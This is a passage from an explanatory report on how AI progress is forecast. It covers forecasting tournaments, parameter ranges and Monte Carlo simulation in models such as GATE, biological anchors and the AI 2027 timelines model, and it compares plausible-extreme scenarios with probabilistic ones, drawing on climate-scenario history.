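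Comparing whole models takes even more time than scoring a list, and there is little evidence yet that it brings people's views closer together. Molly reports only a small trial of the first step, finding good questions. At a forecasting conference in 2023, half the participants wrote questions about distant outcomes, and the other half judged them along with questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5. The judges didn't know which questions came from the model, and on average they found the model's more informative.

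Better-matched questions might still leave most of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics, because much of it concerns events after 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years. Someone who expects the danger in the 25th century would learn little about it from what happens this decade.

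### Which questions have been answered?

Most of the questions in the two studies are due in 2030 or later, so it is too early to score either side's forecasts as a whole. The trees study has a few earlier deadlines. One question due in 2026 needs two of three things to be true: AI alone has written at least three review articles in reasonably prominent journals, AI alone has written at least three apps in commercial use, and more than 70 per cent of leading mechanical engineering authors say they couldn't do their current research without AI. The third condition can't be checked unless someone surveys those authors, which is a good reason to leave such conditions out of a question.

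One older indicator, the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, has in effect been resolved. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected this in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. In July 2026 AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100 per cent on that year's olympiad. Both groups had expected slower progress. The experts were closer, which counts in their favour on the speed of progress but doesn't show which group is right about extinction, because the two often agreed about near-term AI and still disagreed about the risk.

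More questions will be answered before 2030, but they will be a biased sample, since most questions can't resolve "no" until their deadline and can resolve "yes" at any time. Scoring only the questions answered so far would therefore make forecasters who expected a lot to happen look more accurate than they are.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants for their estimates of extinction risk again once the answers to the 2030 questions are known. This would test whether people change their minds by as much as they said they would. Every VOI score is based on the assumption that they do.

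## How are numerical ranges set in quantitative models?

Tracking the right questions would show the labour ministry the direction of change, but not when AI will be able to do a month of office work unaided. To estimate that date, it needs a model with a low and a high value for each parameter. Several teams have published AI models with these ranges and the reasons for them, so outsiders can check which numbers matter most. Often one or two ranges produce most of the spread in the forecast, but sometimes an equation that has no range matters more than any of them.

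### Where ranges come from

Modellers base their ranges on past trends, physical or economic limits, analogies and expert judgement. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, has an appendix that gives a default, a range and a reason for almost every input.

Ranges based on past trends are the easiest to defend. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line on a graph a great place to start a forecast. GATE cites studies finding that language and image algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, a gain of roughly 10,000 times since 2014. GATE's team thinks another gain of that size is more likely than not. However, a trend depends on the period chosen. METR's time horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards.

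Physical limits can leave a wide range. GATE caps the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ calculations a year, which assumes that chips reach their best possible energy efficiency and use 1 per cent of the Earth's energy budget. The low end of the range for this cap assumes less efficient chips and today's energy consumption. The high end assumes that chips use the whole energy budget, and is nearly six million times the low end. Economic limits often leave a narrower range. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, so GATE assumes that expanding the supply of compute takes about 2 years, with a range of 1 to 4.

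Modellers use analogies when good data aren't available. To estimate how much faster AI hardware and software improve when spending rises, GATE uses a figure from Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented. Once adjusted to measure spending rather than the number of researchers, the figure implies that doubling spending speeds up progress by only about 10 per cent. A chess program is weak evidence about the chip industry, and GATE's upper value assumes that doubling spending would double the rate of progress.

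The sources for a range can also contradict each other. GATE gives three estimates of the maximum possible gain from better algorithms. Its calculation from image recognition suggests 10¹⁰, its comparison with the human brain suggests 10¹², and the past trend supports about 10⁴. GATE's range of 50 to 10⁸ excludes the two higher estimates, though it calls the maximum gain highly speculative.

Finally, modellers can ask experts for an 80 per cent interval. Each expert names a value that they think the quantity has a 10 per cent chance of falling below and another that they think it has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding.

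*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) relied heavily on such intervals. Its model supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The model forecasts the first "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One input was how many months of progress AI would need before it could work without tests to check whether its code is right. Lifland's interval was 0.8 to 45 months, Jurkovic's was 0.5 to 18, and the professional forecasters they consulted gave 1.7 to 58.

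### From an interval to a distribution

A simulation needs a probability for every value, not just two ends. Lifland and Jurkovic mostly used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that can't be negative and that people know only to within some factor. If the 80 per cent interval runs from L to U, then

median = √(L × U)

σ = ln(U/L) / 2.56

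where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. (The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart.) For the doubling time of the time horizon, Lifland and Jurkovic chose 2.5 to 9 months, which gives a median of 4.7 months. They rounded it to 4.5.

The two ends of the range determine the median, so an expert who widens the range out of caution can shift the median by accident. Lifland gave a range of 1 to 48 months for making an AI coder fast and cheap enough, with a median of 6.9. If he had raised the upper end to 96 months to allow for surprises, the median would have risen to 9.8.

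Wide intervals also have long upper tails. The mean of a lognormal is its median times e^(σ²/2), so the mean of Lifland's 1-to-48-month interval is about 22 months, three times the median. The second of his two models with Jurkovic adds up several such delays. Lifland's medians for six of them add up to about 25 months, but the means add up to 68. Adding up the medians by hand therefore underestimates the total delay.

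Modellers avoid this mistake with a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one value for each input from that input's distribution, runs the equations and records the result. After several thousand runs, the 10th percentile of the forecast is the date by which a tenth of the runs have reached the milestone.

When independent inputs are multiplied, the squares of their σ values add up, which gives a quick way to check Lifland's interval of 0.8 to 45 months. He started with a delay of 1 to 18 months, multiplied it by 2 to 10 because it covered only part of the problem, and then by 10 to 50 per cent because earlier progress would have solved much of the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini did the multiplication, and Lifland kept the answer because it seemed roughly right. If the three ranges are independent 80 per cent intervals, the formula gives about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4 months instead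 of 6. The two-month difference hardly matters in a forecast that spans decades, but a reader who sees only the final interval can't tell that it came from three guesses and a rough multiplication.

### A worked example

Suppose the labour ministry starts from METR's 27-hour time horizon of November 2026 and wants to know when AI will manage tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). The number of doublings still needed is

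- for a month: log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6
- for a year: log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month | 9 months | 18 months |
| A working year | 22 months | 43 months |

Switching from the fast trend to the slow one makes the wait 1.9 times as long, while raising the task-length threshold from a month to a year makes it 2.4 times as long. The threshold therefore matters at least as much as the trend, but METR can measure only the trend. The ministry has to decide how long a task AI must handle before an employer could do without the worker, and whether succeeding half the time is good enough.

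The lowest and highest results in the table, 9 and 43 months, come from setting both inputs to their low values or both to their high values. If 167 to 2,000 hours and 3.6 to 7 months are both 80 per cent intervals and the two inputs are independent, a simulation gives a median of about 22 months and an 80 per cent interval of about 12 to 36 months. This interval is narrower than the table's range because few runs draw low values for both inputs or high values for both.

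### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. The largest uncertainty was how much compute the training would take. Cotra used the human brain as a guide and considered six ways of making the comparison, according to Epoch AI's summary. Each figure below is the number of calculations needed with 2020 algorithms.

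| Anchor | Central estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short training tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Everything that nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

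The remaining 10 per cent was for the possibility that all six were much too low.

These estimates span 13 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Cotra could rule out part of the low end with existing evidence. Taken literally, the first anchor gave a substantial chance that a system trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft II, would be transformative. AlphaStar plainly was not, so Cotra moved the estimate up. The high end was much harder to test.

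Cotra assumed three simple trends. Algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these multiply the effective compute available for that run by about 2.5 each year. While all three trends last, each tenfold increase in the compute required therefore delays the forecast date by about two and a half years. Assuming long rather than short training tasks raises the requirement by five factors of ten, which adds about 13 years. Epoch AI reports that Cotra considered the length of these tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

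The model gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the bottom line at the time as a roughly 15 per cent chance by 2036, with a median around 2050. She warned when she first posted the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, that she had not pinned down many of the inputs well. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for bounding the date.

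The width of a range also depends on how the modeller combines estimates. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum discussion of a review of Cotra's report, describes the standard rule for combining two bell-curve estimates of the same quantity, which is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose one estimate of the requirement is 10³² and another is 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The rule gives 10³⁴ with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is narrower than either original estimate. Cotra's method, which assigns each hypothesis a probability, would give the same centre but a standard deviation of 2.8 orders of magnitude. The wider range is more appropriate here because the standard rule is meant for independent measurements, whereas the anchors are rival theories, most of which must be wrong.

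### Davidson's model and linked inputs

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement and asked how long takeoff would last, defining takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model's results depend most on the range for the gap in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) between those two points. His best guess for the gap was a factor of 10⁴, and he considered anything from 10 to 10⁸ plausible.

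Davidson used several kinds of evidence to estimate this gap, and they gave different estimates. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 10⁵. Differences in brain size between people, and between people and chimpanzees, suggested only about 10². If the hardest jobs require training on tasks that last a month instead of a few seconds, the gap would be more than 10⁵. He calls all of this evidence weak, and his range is essentially a judgement about how far to trust each kind.

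A simple calculation that assumed a gap of 10⁴ and no AI help with research gave a takeoff of eight years. The full model, in which AI increasingly automates research, gave five years. The Monte Carlo simulation gave a median of three years, even though the best guess for every input was unchanged.

Part of that last drop came from a link between two inputs. If AGI needs only 100 times as much compute as today's largest system, the gap can't be 10⁴, because a gap that large would have started below today's level. Simulations that draw a low compute requirement for AGI must therefore also have a small gap. This constraint lowered the median gap to about 10³·³ and the median takeoff to about four years. The rest of the drop came from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. In the final results, takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more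 than 12.5 years in another tenth.

GATE handles the same problem by defining the gap as a share of the distance between today's largest system and full automation, with a default of 0.55 and a range of 0.4 to 0.8. The gap therefore can't exceed the distance, whichever values a user picks. A modeller who can rewrite an input this way doesn't have to estimate a correlation.

Treating linked inputs as independent can make a forecast either too narrow or too wide. Suppose a milestone is 4 doublings away, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 8, and each doubling takes 5 months, with an interval of 2.5 to 10. The median wait is 20 months, but its 80 per cent interval depends on how the two inputs are linked:

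| How the inputs are linked | 80 per cent interval for the wait |
|---|---|
| A long distance always comes with slow doublings | 5 to 80 months |
| No link | 7.5 to 53 months |
| A long distance always comes with fast doublings | 20 months exactly |

The first kind of link is plausible if a general difficulty, such as a shortage of good training data, would hold AI back in every respect. The last can arise from the choice of test, because AI improves quickly on easy, tidy tasks but has to reach a longer time horizon on them before the result means much for real work. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled positively correlated delays in their second model because they thought the difficulties were probably related.

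Links between inputs also matter when people use ready-made settings. GATE's website offers bundles that set the parameters to their 5th or 95th percentiles. Two independent inputs have only a 1-in-400 chance of both exceeding their 95th percentiles, so a run with every parameter set this way is much more extreme than a 5th or 95th percentile outcome.

The main range in GATE is for the compute required for full automation. It runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, with a default of 10³⁶·⁵, and all three numbers come from Cotra's 2020 report. GATE also has detailed equations for investment, chip supply and economic output, but they can't make its dates more certain than the compute range allows.

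### What drove the AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain. The simpler of their two models starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability in early 2025 and counts the doublings needed to reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. Each forecaster estimated that final horizon himself. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, with an interval from 16 hours to 2 years. Lifland's was 10 years, with an interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought 6 months would be enough on real work, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier and the people in its human comparison are less expert.

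The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45 per cent to superexponential growth, modelled as each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. The remaining 10 per cent was for doublings that each take 10 per cent longer than the one before.

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to see which ones change the result. The table does this for Lifland's numbers, one input at a time, and leaves out any help AI gives to research. With exponential growth and every input at its central value, the threshold is 16.3 doublings and 73 months away.

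| Input changed | Months to threshold, fast end | Months to threshold, slow end |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time: 2.5 or 9 months | 41 | 147 |
| Threshold: 1 month or 1,200 years | 42 | 104 |
| Shape: doublings get 10% shorter or 10% longer | 37 | 168 |

The shape of the curve matters most but has the least data to support it. Unlike in the ministry's example, the trend matters more than the threshold here, because Lifland's interval for the doubling time is much wider than 3.6 to 7 months.

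Changing one input at a time can miss interactions between them. If the doublings get shorter, moving the threshold from 1 month to 1,200 years delays the result by 13 months, from 28 to 41. With exponential growth, the same change delays it by 62 months. A modeller who tested the threshold on only one of the curves would misjudge how much it matters.

### The dispute over the curve

In mid-2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, published a long critique of the model. Its central objection was that the superexponential curve produces an early date almost whatever else goes in. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the last, then even infinitely many doublings take only

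4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around December 2028, whatever the starting horizon or threshold. One reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

However, the median in that test moved to 2035, so the objection holds for the superexponential runs but not for the whole model. Lifland and Jurkovic also respond to the nanosecond test on their page, arguing that the starting horizon and the chance of superexponential growth are linked, so anyone who greatly lowers the horizon should lower the chance too. That is a fair reply, but the original code did not contain this link, and a user who changed one input would not have known to change the other.

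The critique's second objection was that the data could not support the choice of curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Even the model's "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially, because a separate part of the model sped up progress as AI began to help with research.

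Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several corrections, including that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical output, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary but defended the general idea. They argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also argued that an AI that outperformed people at every task length might have no finite time horizon. titotal doubted the first argument, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

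This reflected a disagreement about what a model is for. titotal wanted strong reasoning or a good match with past data before anyone based decisions on a model. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that no model could include every important influence and also test each one against data, and that theirs was still the best available. They have a point that leaving out an influence amounts to guessing that its effect is zero. But this argument only supports including superexponential growth as one possibility, not fixing the reduction at exactly 10 per cent, as the April version did.

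Lifland had already changed that in May, after comments from another reader. The reduction now varied between runs, and the chance of superexponential growth increased with the time horizon. In the simpler model, these two changes to the curve delayed the median by about 1 and 5 months. A correction to the research equations, which had not properly allowed for ideas becoming harder to find, delayed it by 13 months, more than the other two changes combined. Altogether, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the new version.

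AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models in December. It still extrapolates METR's time horizons to the point when AI can do all of a company's coding. It then models how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and how far AI can keep improving itself. The group says data support only some of the parameter values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

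The choice of growth curve still has a large effect. With Kokotajlo's parameters, changing from superexponential to exponential growth delays the predicted date of full coding automation by five years, to 2034. Also setting the doubling time to about 4 months, which is closer to the recent trend, brings the date forward to 2030. Kokotajlo was not sure that the threshold should stay the same in these tests, because a different curve implies a different idea of what a time horizon measures.

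The new model also links the inputs for coding and research taste, so simulations in which AI learns to code quickly also tend to have a fast takeoff. The feedback loop is at least as strong as the one in the AI 2027 model in 17 per cent of all runs, compared with 35 per cent of runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Planning for an early superhuman coder therefore also means planning for less time after it.

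### When the equations are wrong

A parameter range covers uncertainty about a number in an equation, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong or incomplete. Davidson's model and Cotra's used the same distribution for the compute requirement, but Davidson's gave a median date ten years earlier, mainly because it included AI speeding up research and assumed higher spending. Sampling from Cotra's ranges would not have revealed that difference. Similarly, the AI Futures Model's central date for a superhuman coder is up to five years later than that of the simpler AI 2027 model, and changes to the modeling of research account for about three of those years.

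Programming mistakes can also affect every run of a model. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported that their second model had miscalculated the speed-up from AI assistance. In their example, halfway to a superhuman coder, the model calculated progress as 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.87 times. The mistake affected all of the thousands of runs and moved the median by about nine months.

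A sensitivity analysis can also give false comfort if its range is too narrow. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when they would reach 1.5, about the level of the best human. They assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0 and found that moving this ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never get there. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that there was good reason to expect higher scores to be possible. They may well be right, but the test could not have shown it, because every ceiling they tried was above the target. (The fitted curve only informed the forecast, since both forecasters entered their own dates.)

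GATE's team acknowledges that sensitivity analysis can't make up for what the model leaves out, including the supply of data and any technological progress outside AI. The team warns users to keep three parameters within their recommended ranges, partly because more extreme values make the calculation unstable, so those ranges reflect the software's limits as well as what is plausible. An optional extension lets the model's investors doubt whether AI will ever automate everything, but the simulation still assumes that it will.

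Forecasters usually allow for such problems by adjusting the result. Davidson widened the 80 per cent interval for takeoff from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years. Lifland moved the December model's median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. These adjustments are sensible but depend entirely on the forecaster's judgement. Sarma and colleagues propose adding independent checks, in which outsiders challenge a model's core assumptions and compare its predictions with what happens.

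A team can also run several structures and show the results separately. For the labour ministry, this means repeating the calculation from 27 hours with three curves. The first doubling takes 3.6 months in all three, but later doublings get 10 per cent shorter in one, stay the same in another and get 10 per cent longer in the third.

| Threshold | Doublings get shorter | No change | Doublings get longer |
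|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 9 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| A working year | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| Ten working years | 23 months | 34 months | 53 months |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a month-long task, so the ministry would do better to examine the doubling time and whether METR's tasks resemble office work. For a ten-year project, the curve alone shifts the forecast date by two and a half years. If the ministry's plan depends on a threshold that distant, it should look at all three dates, not just their average.

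## Should the ends of a range be plausible extremes or probabilities?

The labour ministry now has two kinds of range that look alike. The AI 2027 model gives 80 per cent intervals, which are meant to miss the true value one time in five. The British scenarios have axes from 1 to 5, and nobody has stated how likely an outcome beyond either end would be. A team that treats the two kinds of range as the same will misjudge how likely its plan is to cover what happens.

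### What the ends can mean

The ends of a range can be hard limits, plausible extremes or quantiles. A hard limit is a value that the quantity can't pass, for reasons of logic or physics. A plausible extreme is the furthest value that the team thinks worth considering. A quantile is a value that the quantity has a stated probability of falling below. For example, the 10th and 90th percentiles are the ends of an 80 per cent interval. The table uses invented figures for the share of insurers that will settle claims without human review in 2030.

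| Ends of the range | Example | What it means if the outcome falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | 0 and 100 per cent | Somebody has made a mistake in the definition or the measurement |
| Plausible extremes | 1 and 80 per cent | The team misjudged what was plausible, or left something out on purpose |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 4 and 45 per cent | Perhaps nothing, since this should happen one time in five |

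The UK Government Office for Science's June 2026 axes end at plausible extremes. Scores of 1 and 5 are not absolute limits and depend on the present situation and the target year. A score of 1 for adoption still means widespread use, because AI is already widespread. A score of 5 for security still allows some malicious use, because nobody could prevent all of it. The office treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside its scope.

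When a plan relies on several quantile ranges at once, the chance that all of them hold is lower than the probability attached to each one. If six independent drivers each have an 80 per cent interval, the chance that all six fall within their intervals is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Plausible extremes are usually wider, so they are better for finding where a plan would fail, but they don't show how often it would fail.

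### What counts as plausible

Climate researchers have had to define "plausible" because their scenarios feed into the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which describes the newest set of scenarios, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is "non-negligible", and they deliberately give no number. A likelihood is negligible when it is too low to matter for the purpose at hand, so the designer of a nuclear power station has to consider floods that the organiser of a village fair can ignore. They also suggest checking whether a chain of causes consistent with current science could lead to the outcome. They acknowledge that the judgement is subjective and that the real future may lie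 outside their range.

Scenario planners in business often use "plausible" differently. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes a method taught at Oxford in which a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". Managers need to see how it could happen, and it should challenge one of their assumptions. If new evidence makes a future extremely unlikely, a climate modeller has a reason to drop it, but a business planner might keep it because it still tests an assumption.

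A scenario's plausibility can also depend on its assumptions. The climate scenarios leave out the damage warming would do to the economy, and the British AI scenarios leave out new British policy. A future with mass unemployment and no government response may be plausible if we assume no new policy, but still be quite unlikely, because a government would probably respond.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

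The Government Office for Science wrote its scenarios for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the full range of possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. It argues that more data or calculation can't remove this kind of uncertainty. Its five scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, since the real future could combine parts of several or move from one to another. Probabilities assigned to the five would therefore not have to add up to 100 per cent, and it would be hard to say what each one referred to.

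Participants at a climate workshop in Bangkok concluded that the likelihood of an individual scenario is "impossible to define", but that researchers can estimate a bounded range (IPCC, 2023). An event such as warming of more than 4°C by 2100 can have a probability. But a scenario with a particular population, energy system and set of treaties is one of countless similar scenarios, so the probability of that exact one is close to zero.

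Probabilities can also seem more precise than they are. A figure of 15 per cent looks like a measurement even if it is the average of six guesses. Some researchers have published probabilities for future emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to use them because the figures depend on choices of method and subjective judgements that the field does not widely share.

Probabilities can also lead readers to dismiss an outcome before considering its consequences. In early 2025 Unum Limited, a British insurer that sells income protection and other employee benefits, was preparing its strategy for 2030. Its executives had mostly extended current trends and expected AI to disrupt employment moderately. The strategy team gave workshop groups cards with opposing claims, for example that AI would create high-skilled jobs or that it would displace workers widely. Each group had to work out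 how events could lead to its outcome by 2040. If the displacement card had carried a 10 per cent label, the executives might have put it aside before asking how displacement would affect a company that insures employees. Ramirez and colleagues consider the exercise a success, but one of them works for Unum, and nobody ran the same workshop with probabilities on the cards.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND take a middle position. They want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, as defence planners do. A defence ministry prepares for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the conflict is plausible and would have grave consequences. They also point out that an official can learn little from a "20 percent chance" about whether a policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead, such as how a forecast would differ under another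 investment plan.

The comparison with defence has limits. No ministry can prepare for every plausible war, and one that spends more on preparing for a war over Taiwan than for other contingencies has already made a rough judgement of likelihood, even if it hasn't written down a probability.

### The case for putting them in

If authors give no probabilities, readers supply their own. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier of AI until 2030, but in "Open Frontier", one of its five scenarios, many companies and countries compete there. An attentive reader will infer that the office considers this scenario less likely than some of the others, though a hurried reader may give each of the five a 20 per cent chance. The office has not endorsed either reading and gives no probabilities to check them against.

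Without probabilities, planners also can't compare the cost of preparing with the cost of being unprepared. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Suppose an income-support system would cost the labour ministry £300 million to build in advance, and would save £2 billion if mass redundancies came before 2030. Leaving aside other benefits and the ministry's attitude to risk, the system is worth building if the probability of mass redundancies is above

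300 / 2,000 = 15 per cent

This weakens the objection about false precision, because the ministry only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 15 per cent. If its advisers' estimates run from 25 to 60 per cent, it can build the system without settling their disagreement. If they run from 5 to 30 per cent, it should look for better evidence or a cheaper first step.

Finally, nobody can score a range whose ends have no probabilities. For an 80 per cent interval from L to U, a standard rule is

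score = (U − L) + 10 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

and lower is better. Suppose half of insurers settle claims without human review in 2030. The interval of 4 to 45 per cent in the table misses by 5 points and scores 41 + 50 = 91. A forecaster who gave 0 to 100 per cent to be safe would score 100, and one who gave 10 to 55 per cent would score 45. The rule penalises both excessive width and overconfidence. A team that offers plausible extremes pays no such price for widening them.

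### The dispute over the 2000 emissions scenarios

Climate scientists had this argument 25 years ago. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, which it presented as equally valid and without probabilities. The following year, its assessment combined such scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know whether 5.8°C was a remote possibility or about as likely as 3°C, and that if the experts would not tell them, people who knew less would guess. Schneider also showed that treating every scenario as equally likely implies that extreme warming is less likely than moderate warming. Suppose, for example, that emissions can be low, medium or high and add 1, 2 or 3 units of warming, and that the climate's sensitivity can do the same.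 Three of the nine combinations give the middle total of 4 units and only one gives the maximum of 6, so if all nine are equally likely, 4 units is three times as likely as 6.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, while future emissions depend on human choices that nobody can repeat. They also feared that people would mistake experts' opinions for knowledge. Conditional probabilities address only part of their objection. A forecaster can estimate emissions on the assumption that a certain policy stays in place, but somebody still has to judge how people will behave under that policy.

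### How readers misread RCP8.5

The history of a later scenario, RCP8.5, suggests that Schneider was right about readers. Modellers published it in 2011, and it has carbon dioxide emissions tripling and coal use increasing fivefold by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that its developers chose it to represent the high end of the "baseline" scenarios, which assume no additional climate policy. It was at about the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time.

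That percentile gives the scenario's place among the scenarios modellers had published, which aren't a random sample of all possible futures. It also applies only to worlds without new climate policy. Even so, many people presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the path the world would follow if nothing changed. Hausfather and his co-authors attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

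In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked other researchers to stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario as the most likely outcome. They argued that falling clean energy costs and a plateau in coal use were making it less plausible every year. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year because total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 per cent of it. Their point was fair for the recent past and the next few decades, but 15 years of agreement are weak evidence about how much coal the world will burn in the 2090s.

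RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than a continuation of today's policies. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that progress in policy and technology accounts for only about 0.7°C of that difference, and that the rest arises because the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5. Anyone who mistook RCP8.5 for the baseline would therefore overstate the progress by a factor of about 2.4.

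When researchers retired the scenario in 2026, President Trump announced that the IPCC had admitted its projections were wrong. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) calls this claim false. People who had mistaken the scenario for a prediction, rather than a plausible extreme, could now take its retirement as a sign that the prediction had failed.

### The new high end

Van Vuuren and colleagues consider the old high end implausible because of the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. The highest of their seven new scenarios, "High", has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon existing climate policies and clean technology gets cheaper more slowly. They state that it is not business as usual, and they expect people to judge it less likely than the scenarios in the middle of the range. They do not call the "Medium" scenario,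 which continues 2025 policies, the most likely.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The new "High" scenario reaches 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. It has about half the emissions of SSP5-8.5 over the rest of the century. The top scenarios of the three previous generations all reached between 4.6 and 4.9°C.

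The figure of 3.3°C is a median. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 2.6 to 4.4°C, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond, so a reader who took 3.3°C as the ceiling would miss much of the risk. The result combines a plausible extreme for emissions with quantiles for the climate's response. This division seems sensible, because researchers can check a climate model against past temperatures but have no comparable record of governments abandoning climate policy.

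The labour ministry could divide its drivers in the same way. It could use plausible extremes for government action, which depends largely on a few political decisions, and quantiles for the growth of METR's time horizons, for which it has data. It could then publish a probability range for capability under each extreme of government action.

### Why detail makes a scenario less likely

A scenario with many steps is less likely than any one of its steps. If ten steps each have a 90 per cent chance and are independent, the chance of all ten is

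0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

The steps in a good story usually depend on each other, which can greatly change their joint probability. If ten steps each have a 90 per cent probability and all happen or fail together, the joint probability is 90 per cent, but if each fails in a different tenth of possible futures, it is zero. The correct method is to multiply the probability of the first step by that of the second given the first, and so on.

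Readers tend to judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1983, after an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension was. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the suspension alone must be at least as likely as both events together. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

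Adding detail can thus make a scenario more plausible in the business planner's sense but less likely. A team that tests its scenarios by asking whether people find them believable may favour the best-told ones.

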